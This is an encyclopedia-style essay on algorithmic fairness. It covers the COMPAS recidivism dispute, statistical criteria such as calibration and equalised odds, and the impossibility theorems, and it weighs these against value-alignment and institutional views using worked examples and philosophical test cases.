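# Is Algorithmic Fairness a Statistical Criterion or a Question of Value Alignment?

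## The COMPAS dispute and the two answers to it

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research in computer science, philosophy and law on when it is fair to use an algorithm's predictions about people and how anyone could tell. Banks use such predictions to grant loans, employers to sort applicants, and courts to set bail. Much of the field grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). Northpointe, the company that developed the tool, computes the score from 137 questions, none of them about race, which are answered by defendants or from their criminal records.

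In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, in *Machine Bias*, accused COMPAS of bias against Black people. Its reporters had obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials use COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and had checked who had a new arrest on record within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 people. The reporters treated scores of 1 to 4 as low and scores of 5 or above as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to have received a low score (47.7% against 28.0%).

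People can lose their liberty because of such mistakes. ProPublica described a Wisconsin judge who looked at the COMPAS scores of a man convicted of stealing a lawnmower, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sent him to state prison for two years. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have imposed without the scores.

Northpointe replied that the score was equally predictive for both races. About 60% of the defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race. The rates were also similar at each individual score. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of the white and 61% of the Black defendants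 reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp) reached the same conclusion with regression models, finding that adding race to the score did not improve predictions of a new arrest. Northpointe called the unequal error rates a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted the arithmetic but stood by its finding, quoting the statistician Andrew Gelman's point that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

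Some of the argument was about method. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had built the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had forced three risk categories into two. The choice of cut-off mattered less than they implied. When they counted only the top category as high risk, the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label fell to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms than before. Barenstein, in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), later showed a more damaging error. ProPublica had misapplied its cut-off date, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this also changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, but it barely changes the unequal error rates, so ProPublica's central accusation still holds.

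### The criteria, from one table

ProPublica's counts for the two groups are enough to define most of the criteria in the dispute. "Reoffended" here means a new arrest within two years, and "flagged" means a score of 5 or more. These are the original counts, before Barenstein's correction.

| | Did not reoffend, not flagged | Did not reoffend, flagged | Reoffended, not flagged | Reoffended, flagged | Total |
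|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 | 2,454 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. It is 51% for the Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for the white defendants (966 of 2,454).

The *false positive rate* takes everyone who did not reoffend and asks what share the tool flagged anyway: 805 of 1,795 Black defendants, or 45%, and 349 of 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. The *false negative rate* takes everyone who did reoffend and asks what share the tool failed to flag: 28% and 48%. *Equalised odds*, also called equal error rates, requires both rates to match across groups. The term comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y for the outcome (1 if it occurs), Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group.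 Their condition is that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

This means that once the actual outcome is fixed, group membership makes no further difference to the prediction. COMPAS fails this test. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. For bail, the favourable outcome is not reoffending, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

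*Predictive parity* compares the share of people flagged by the tool who reoffended across groups. That share was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers these shares close enough to equal, and Northpointe based its defence on predictive parity.

Even experts have confused this quantity with the false positive rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. ProPublica made the same mistake in its reply to Northpointe, describing the 45% and 23% as shares of the higher-risk defendants. With that denominator, the figures would be 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, and the disparity that started the dispute would be reversed.

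*Calibration within groups* applies to the score itself, before anyone chooses a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines it for scores that are probabilities. Among the people in each group who receive a score of 0.6, 60% should have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so its defenders checked a looser condition, which Chouldechova calls simply calibration. It requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. COMPAS meets it approximately. Flores and colleagues give rates for whole risk categories. In the high-risk category, 73% of white and 75% of Black defendants reoffended, but in the low-risk category the rates were 29% and 35%, a nontrivial difference.

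Equal error rates have two counterparts for scores, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *balance for the positive class* and *balance for the negative class*. The first requires that people who will reoffend receive the same average score in each group, and the second requires the same for people who will not.

*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, regardless of outcomes. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants. Neither side in the dispute asked for demographic parity, and Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predictions of crime, though she thinks it suits hiring or admissions, where the law may require it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant that compares only people who are alike in some factor that everyone accepts as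 legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions, so someone has to decide which factors are legitimate.

The philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven such criteria. Besides those above, they include equality between groups in the share of correct predictions among people the tool did not flag, the overall error rate, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and the ratio of people flagged to people who actually have the outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because anyone with the predictions, outcomes and groups can check them without knowing how the algorithm works. This helps with a product like COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret.

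Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness* in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). It requires that any two people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment, which no table of group totals can test. The formal version assumes a measure of distance between people and requires that the treatment of two people differ by no more than the distance between them. Someone has to supply that measure, which for bail means deciding whether two defendants with the same record but different housing or employment count as similar.

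ProPublica and Northpointe applied different criteria to the same data, and each correctly reported how the tool performed on its own criterion. Northpointe could not have changed the tool to satisfy both, because Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved that no imperfect score can do so when base rates differ between groups.

All the outcome-based criteria also assume that the label, the recorded quantity a model is trained to predict, accurately reflects the outcome that matters. Here the label is a new arrest, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for new crime, presumably the court's real concern. Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests of Black people for the same conduct. If so, every rate in the table except the share flagged is distorted, and recalculating the rates from the same records will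 not reveal the distortion.

### What value alignment means

The gap between a recorded quantity and what people want from a system is also a problem in value alignment, the task of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The technical part of the task is getting values into a system, either by writing down an objective or by having the system learn one from people's choices and judgements. The normative part is deciding which values to use and who has the right to choose them, given that people disagree.

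*Intent alignment* is a narrower aim than value alignment, requiring only that a system try to do what its operator wants. If a county wants a tool that forecasts arrests and buys one that does, the tool is aligned with the county's intent. Value alignment also includes the question of whether forecasting arrests is the right basis for deciding who waits for trial in jail. Defendants, and the people whom a released defendant might harm, also have a claim to be heard on that question. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical work on alignment deals with one person and one machine, and they argue for attention to alignment with a whole society. They count racially biased recommendations in criminal justice, with ProPublica's investigation as an example, among cases of what they call "social value misalignment".

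### Three theses about fairness

We can now state the two answers in the title more precisely, along with a third that rejects the terms of the question.

The *statistical thesis* holds that an algorithm's fairness consists in some relation between predictions, outcomes and group membership, or at least requires such a relation. If equalised odds were the whole of fairness, an algorithm that satisfied it could not be unfair, whereas if it were only necessary, the algorithm might still be unfair for some other reason. Computer scientists often call their criteria "definitions of fairness", which suggests the stronger version, but Hedden reads them charitably as proposing necessary conditions. He also separates both versions from the weaker claim that violating a criterion is some evidence of unfairness. A person can accept that claim and still reject the statistical thesis entirely.

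According to the *misspecification thesis*, each criterion is a candidate specification of a contested value. A specification is the stated objective, label and constraints that tell a system what to do. On this view, choosing predictive parity over equalised odds is already a moral choice, and an algorithm is unfair when its specification, or whatever it has learned instead, departs from the values it ought to serve. Chouldechova's remark that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" fits this thesis, although she does not frame it in terms of alignment.

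The *institutional thesis* is that fairness is a property of courts, police forces, lenders and the rules they follow, and that an algorithm by itself is neither fair nor unfair. On this view, the important question in Broward County was whether the county should jail people before trial based on a forecast, not which error rate to equalise. The county could, for instance, end money bail and monitor people electronically, an option that Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised in 2016. Some writers come close to this position without quite holding it. Huq (2019) would judge a criminal justice algorithm by its long-term effects on racial stratification, but that still means judging the algorithm. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that treating a clash between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory", but a defender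 of the misspecification thesis could say the same.

The statistical and misspecification theses can both be true. Suppose the values that ought to govern bail require a score to mean the same thing for every group. Then calibration is necessary for fairness in bail, as the statistical thesis holds, and an uncalibrated score is also misspecified. Defenders of the two theses would still disagree about whether calibration matters in its own right, for any prediction about anyone, or only where some further value requires it. The institutional thesis is harder to combine with either, since it holds that an algorithm on its own cannot be fair or unfair. Its defenders can still use unequal error rates as evidence about the court that relies on the scores.

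## What theorems and benchmark tests show about competing criteria

An invented example shows why Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica by adjusting its tool. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a tool gives everyone a risk score of either 0.8 or 0.2. It gives 0.8 to 500 people in A and 200 in B. The score is calibrated within both groups, meaning that 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers are later arrested again. A court flags everyone who scores 0.8.

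| | Flagged, outcome | Flagged, no outcome | Not flagged, outcome | Not flagged, no outcome | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 32% | 5.9% | 50% |

In both groups, 80% of the people flagged have the outcome. Yet among people without the outcome, those in A are more than three times as likely to be flagged, even though the score is not biased against A. This happens because the court flags more people in A, which produces more mistaken flags, and A has fewer people without the outcome.

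### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova derived the general relation. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The tool rightly flags Np(1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags N(1 − p)FPR. Write PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) for the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is then (1 − PPV)/PPV. Equating this with the ratio of the two counts and rearranging gives

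FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group B, 0.32/0.68 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.5 = 0.059, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR. The only exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, which makes both sides of the equation zero, and a tool that never flags anyone correctly.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about the score itself. Calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class can all hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. A short proof uses the fact that the scores in a calibrated group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. This means that px + (1 − p)y = p, where p is the group's base rate, x is the average score of people with the outcome and y is the average score of people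 without it. Rearranging gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p), so two groups with the same x and y must have the same base rate, unless x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. In the example, x is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, and y is 0.32 in A and 0.24 in B. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so the result covers a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

Chouldechova also showed how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a court gives flagged defendants the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between the groups by the gap between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With sentences of five years and one year, people in A who will not reoffend would serve almost seven months longer on average than those in B.

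A tool could instead have false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. In B it would flag 256 people correctly and 136 wrongly, so its precision would be 65% in B and 80% in A. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag less seriously for a defendant from B, which is the kind of unequal treatment that calibration is supposed to prevent.

That tool would also need better information about B than the scores in the example contain. With only those scores, the court would have to use Hardt and colleagues' 2016 method, which applies different rules to each group and makes some decisions at random. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, its best option would be to flag a random 68% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers, and a random 8% of B's low scorers. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 46%. Precision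 would still differ, at 80% for A and 65% for B, and the number of mistakes would rise from 400 to about 536.

Requiring a rule to perform equally well for every group can worsen its overall performance, even when that is the only fairness criterion. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that if even the best possible rule makes mistakes about some group, a rule that performs equally well for every group can do no better overall than the best achievable for that group. Small samples and models too simple to capture a group's patterns can create further disparities. Than's result on small samples is a worst case over all possible data, so it does not predict the disparity in any particular court.

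### A fixed total of unfairness

The theorems of 2016 and 2017 are mainly about exact equality, which real tools never achieve. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how far a score misses each criterion and prove that the misses add up to a fixed total:

weighted error imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × gap in group prevalence.

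Error imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Each difference is weighted more heavily where there are more people and the two groups are more evenly mixed. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and what happened (1 or 0). The gap in group prevalence is group A's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who do not. The identity requires the score to be calibrated for the whole population, but not within each group.

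In the example, group A accounts for 500 of the 820 people with the outcome (61.0%) and 500 of the 1,180 without it (42.4%), a gap of 0.186. The mean squared error is 0.16, so the total is 0.16 × 0.186 = 0.0298. All of it is error imbalance, because the score is calibrated within both groups. A's average score is higher than B's by 0.18 among people with the outcome (weight 0.098) and by 0.085 among people without it (weight 0.144). Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives 0.0298. The lottery would replace the imbalance with miscalibration. It would also raise the total to 0.0365, because choosing flags partly by chance makes the predictions less accurate.

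The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly. If a score meets all three criteria, the left side is zero, so either the mean squared error or the gap in prevalence must also be zero. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score leaves less unfairness to distribute. This is true of the net total, but positive and negative terms can cancel. A score could be far too high for people in A who have the outcome and far too low for people in A who do not, and still have a small total, even though one person's error does nothing to correct another's. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that terms can cancel and do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

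Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS, American census incomes, German loan applications and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. They trained four types of model on a growing number of features. The total fell as accuracy improved and stayed close to the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that it can be estimated well from samples of ordinary size. Their second experiment was more informative, because no theorem determines how popular methods for making models fairer will behave. They ran methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, along with a model that they penalised directly for error imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the total. On COMPAS, reducing the imbalance among people who reoffended increased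 the imbalance among those who did not, until it changed sign.

The conflict between calibration and balance can disappear when the outcome is not simply yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct a counterexample in which the outcome can be any number between 0 and 1 and the model's only input is whether it is above one half. The model predicts 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership has no connection with the outcome. The predictions are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ, yet calibration and balance both hold exactly. The case is artificial, and Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict returns under two plausible conditions, that one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and that average predictions vary no more than the outcomes do. Still,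 a result proved for a yes-or-no outcome such as rearrest may not hold for a model that predicts an amount, such as a patient's medical costs.

### The Pokémon theorem

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can establish that a tool is fair.

Many criteria compare the average of some quantity between two groups. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the average of a variable that is 1 for people who get a flag and 0 for everyone else. Smola and Smola represent the difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds when the arrow is at right angles to its direction. A list of m criteria covers at most m dimensions. If the groups' data differ at all, the arrow has some length, so when every criterion on the list holds, the arrow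 must point in a direction the list does not cover. The criterion that lies along the arrow then fails. Adding it to the list does not solve the problem, because the theorem applies to the longer list too. Equal base rates resolve the older conflicts between criteria, but not this one.

Checking infinitely many cut-offs can certify a single notion of fairness, but this leads back to those conflicts. When base rates differ, demographic parity at every cut-off and equal error rates at every cut-off can hold together only for a score that carries no information about the outcome. Smola and Smola also show how much of each a useful tool must give up. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference between the share of people with the outcome who get a flag and the share of people without it who do can be no larger than

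(gap in flagging rates + largest gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

The tool with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups is exactly at this limit. It flags 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it, a difference of 0.6. It also flags 50.0% of A and 39.2% of B, and dividing that gap of 0.108 by the 0.18 gap in outcome rates gives 0.6 as well. Closing the gap in flagging rates while keeping the error rates equal would make the flags useless, because the tool would then flag people with and without the outcome at the same rate.

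The Pokémon theorem depends on a questionable premise, that any difference between the groups' data is potential unfairness. Smola and Smola use "residual unfairness" to mean the largest violation that remains after a tool passes every test on the list. But the data include everything on record about people, so a criterion can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the tool. If the defendants in group A are two years older on average than those in group B, a criterion that compares average ages fails whatever the tool does, and few people would call the tool unfair for that reason. Identical data would not guarantee fairness either, because a court that jailed people by lottery would pass every comparison between two groups with identical records.

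So the theorem is about certifying that two populations are the same, which no defender of the statistical thesis needs to do. That thesis concerns one particular statistical relation, and a short list of tests can be enough to check it. Smola and Smola note that d tests can certify any class of criteria built from d features. COMPAS scores have only ten values, so comparing the groups at nine cut-offs settles whether demographic parity holds at every possible cut-off. In Smola and Smola's experiment on COMPAS data, the difference left after the best two criteria was already too small to measure. The theorem does justify a warning about audits, since a tool that passes five tests may fail a sixth that matters. Deciding which tests matter is a separate task, and Smola and Smola conclude that people should choose criteria deliberately for each setting.

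### Ways round the theorems

The simplest way around an impossibility result is to accept approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality and may be satisfied with a gap of two, five or ten percentage points. They divided each rate into steps of one point and counted the combinations of error rates and precision that Chouldechova's identity allows. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they report that differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

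This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction, but the theorem does not establish how far the data can be from those conditions at a tolerance people would accept. In the two-group example, if both of A's error rates stay at 20%, all three gaps fit within six points once B's error rates fall to 14%, which brings B's precision to 74%. This requires the tool to be more accurate for B than for A, which the data may not allow.

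The study's experiments on five datasets show less clearly whether real data allow this. Bell and colleagues had a solver choose a set of people to flag, using their recorded outcomes, and asked whether any set met all the constraints at a given level of precision. Often one did, but a model might not be able to identify those people beforehand from what is known about them at the time. For exam results in Ukrainian, where the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, no set of any size worked, though the gap was only six points. Chouldechova's identity explains why. The constraints depend on the ratio between the groups' odds, p/(1 − p), and a gap of a few points can make that ratio large when the outcome is rare. Dividing people by both race and sex makes the constraints even harder to meet, because the largest difference in base rates between the smaller groups is at least as big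 as with either alone.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep the equality exact but apply the two criteria at different stages, requiring calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision made by applying a cut-off to it. The lottery from the two-group example shows how this can work. Among the people it flags, 80% in A and 65% in B have the outcome; among those it does not flag, 35% in A and 20% in B do. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, everyone in A has 0.80 or 0.35 and everyone in B has 0.65 or 0.20. These scores are calibrated within both groups, and a single cut-off of 0.5 produces equal error rates.

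The approach works when, in both groups, the outcome rate is at or above the cut-off among flagged people and below it among unflagged people. Reich and Vijaykumar give a method for finding the most accurate scores that qualify. Applied to COMPAS, the method removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

Calling the scores "calibrated" can obscure the method's drawbacks. The new scores contain less information than the old ones, and some depend on chance. Precision still differs between the groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The scores are also designed for a particular range of cut-offs. In the example, a judge who used a cut-off of 0.7 would flag a third of A and nobody in B.

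In a simulated lending case, Reich and Vijaykumar used survey data to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, and they required only equal opportunity. The most accurate score approved 80% of the more educated applicants who could pay and 66% of the less educated ones. Their method approved 73% of both and raised the lender's loss slightly, from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Withholding sensitive information from the model, a common remedy, was worse for the lender and for applicants in both groups who could pay. Their approval rates fell to 60% and 52%, and the lender's loss rose to 0.591.

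All of this takes base rates as given, but people may change their behaviour if they know how a tool will judge them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model a setting such as tax enforcement, where each person decides whether to comply with a rule. Complying has a private cost c, and a favourable decision, such as no audit, is worth r. If a share T of compliers and a share F of non-compliers get the favourable decision, a person complies when c is at most r(T − F). The base rate of compliance therefore depends on r, which an institution can change by adjusting fines or benefits.

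Penn and Patty first equalise T and F across groups by adding randomness to the decisions. They then set r separately for each group so that both comply at the same rate. This makes the base rates equal, which removes the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. They prove that this is always possible in their model, but it may mean attaching different consequences to the same decision. Suppose compliance costs have the same spread in both groups but are one unit higher on average in one of them. If T is 80% and F is 20%, a favourable decision has to be worth 1.67 units more to members of the higher-cost group. Stakes must be unequal whenever one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. A tax office that set different fines by race for the same audit result would probably face stronger objections than one with unequal error rates. The model does not apply where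 people can no longer change their behaviour, as with past crimes, or where they never chose the outcome, as with illness.

### Testing a repair in eight settings

Even a method that aims at a single criterion can fail to meet it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested post-processing, a common repair that leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a different cut-off for each group. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, incomes, law school records, health care, education and three kinds of benchmark or lending data. Narla used Fairlearn's version and mainly examined whether it narrowed the gap in flagging rates between groups, which demographic parity concerns.

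The repair's effect depended on the size of the initial gap. It narrowed the gap in nine of 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap of more than 20 points, but widened it in three of four that started with a gap of less than five points. In one model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the gap between racial groups fell from 33 points to one.

Much of the failure in the high-gap cases came from measurement. Narla's metric compares the most and least favoured groups, however small they are, and the COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, the repair narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the model had nearly memorised its training data, and the repair narrowed the gap when Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records. The evidence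 that repairs harm tools that are already nearly fair is much weaker. It consists of three cases from two lending datasets, where the gap grew by 0.1 to 2.2 points, and in two of those cases the groups were types of business. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources.

The most instructive case involved loans from Lending Club, an American lender. Before the repair, one model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, because the model had become much harsher to everyone. Predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate of 20%. Demographic parity allows this because it requires only that the groups' rates be equal. Part of the rise may come from the software's rule for choosing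 cut-offs, which counts accuracy on defaulters and on repayers equally. Narla did not run that rule without the fairness constraint, so the two effects cannot be separated, though the cause makes little difference to a borrower who would have repaid.

### Which criterion to give up

Kleinberg and colleagues write that they are not recommending how to handle conflicts between definitions of fairness, and Elzayn and Goldin call their identity descriptive rather than normative. The court in the example could keep the calibrated score and accept that A's members bear more of the false positives. It could run the lottery and accept 136 more mistakes and flags that are less predictive in B. It could pay for better data, which would reduce the problem but not remove it, or it could stop using forecasts to decide whom to jail. The court can calculate the drawbacks of every option except the last,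 but the calculations give it no reason to prefer one.

The theorems show that if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, an imperfect risk score cannot be fair to groups with different base rates. A defender of the statistical thesis can drop one of the criteria or accept that almost every risk score in use is unfair. Someone who believes that only calibration matters will consider the score in the example fair, with an unfortunate side effect. That belief may be wrong, but no theorem about the criteria can show that it is. The conflict also gives only limited support to the misspecification thesis. People have to choose between the criteria, but one choice might still be correct for every prediction about people, as some defenders of the statistical thesis believe. Testing that belief requires cases in which people can judge whether a prediction is fair without first assuming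 a criterion.

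## Philosophical test cases: is any statistical criterion required for fairness?

To test whether fairness requires a statistical criterion, philosophers describe a plainly fair predictor and check whether it meets the criterion. A single case where it does not, even an unrealistic one, is enough to establish that fairness does not require the criterion. Similarly, a plainly unfair predictor that meets a criterion proves that meeting it does not guarantee fairness.

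It is easy to invent an unfair predictor that meets a statistical fairness criterion. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher describes a college whose admissions tool accurately predicts which white applicants will graduate but picks Black applicants at random. If the tool recommends the same share of each group, it meets demographic parity, and its false positive rates could happen to match too. An unfair predictor can also be calibrated. A bank that wanted to turn away Black borrowers could score applicants by postcode alone. The philosopher Benjamin Eva points out that those scores would be calibrated by race if Black and white residents of the same postcode defaulted at similar rates. It is harder to settle whether a predictor must meet any of these criteria to be fair.

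### People, coins and rooms

Much of the debate concerns a case that Hedden describes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person in a population receives a random coin and enters a random room, A or B. The coins have different biases, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. On average, no other method does as well. Hedden asks whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. This one clearly is not, because it ignores the rooms and the labels have no connection with them.

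Suppose room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B contains ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose also that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Each room then has ten people whose coins land heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictor still fails ten of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list:

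| What the criterion compares | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
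| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Only calibration within groups holds. Of the people with a score of 0.75, 75% get heads, and the other scores are accurate in the same way. Unequal base rates cause the conflicts in the impossibility theorems, but they don't cause the violations of the other criteria here. A predictor could satisfy both calibration and balance by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but it would have to ignore all the information on the labels.

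The rooms differ because A contains clear cases and B contains close ones. A prediction of tails is usually right for a coin labelled 0.125 and often wrong for one labelled 0.4. Ian Ayres first discussed this problem, called *infra-marginality*, in 2002, and Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel brought it into the debate about algorithms in 2018. On their view, a fair rule treats borderline people alike, so the least risky person it flags in one group should be as risky as the least risky person it flags in the other. Error rates also cover people far from the cut-off, so they depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the rule treats its members. If each room had received half of the coins of each kind, all ten measures would match on average, though nobody's coin, score or prediction would have changed.

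Hedden considers the objection that a prediction cannot be unfair when nothing depends on it. He replies that we could add prizes for particular predictions and outcomes without treating anyone worse because of their room. He also offers a version without coins, in which the people scored by any calibrated tool that predicts reoffending or default, even one whose inputs reflect past injustice, are assigned to the two rooms at random. The tool can fail the same ten criteria, yet it is not unfair to anyone because of their room. With thousands of people, random assignment would usually keep the gaps between the rooms small, but one possible case is enough for the argument.

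Unlike room assignment, race has been a basis of oppression, and it influences both how people behave and what a tool can record about them. Hedden accepts this, and also that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk. He therefore allows that a violation of one of the ten criteria may be evidence that a tool relies on group membership or a proxy for it, but he denies that the violation is itself unfairness.

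If a tool has unjust effects, the best remedy may be to change something other than the tool. Hedden draws an analogy with a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. He thinks a city would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners than to abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions. For bail, the equivalent might be to reform the criminal justice system or to use different cut-offs for different groups.

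### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates, the criterion behind ProPublica's main accusation. In his example, the organisers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but they know only each person's stride length. They exclude everyone whose stride reaches a cut-off, at which men and women alike have, say, an 80% chance of being too tall. This excludes 40 of the 80 men who would have fitted (50%) and 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted (20%). These false positive rates differ because men tend to be taller, not because anyone overestimated the men's heights.

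To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall. For COMPAS, it would mean jailing some white defendants and releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. People who favour that as a remedy for injustice may like it less in Long's next example, where officials give cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so some of them would be denied money that white defendants with the same risk received.

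Long thinks that any decision based on an uncertain prediction exposes people to a risk of error, and that a fair procedure has a cut-off that gives proper weight to their interests. Once the cut-off is right, fairness requires calibration, but equalizing false positive rates does not make the procedure fairer. He does not conclude that courts use COMPAS fairly, and he thinks the focus on false positive rates makes the real unfairness harder to diagnose.

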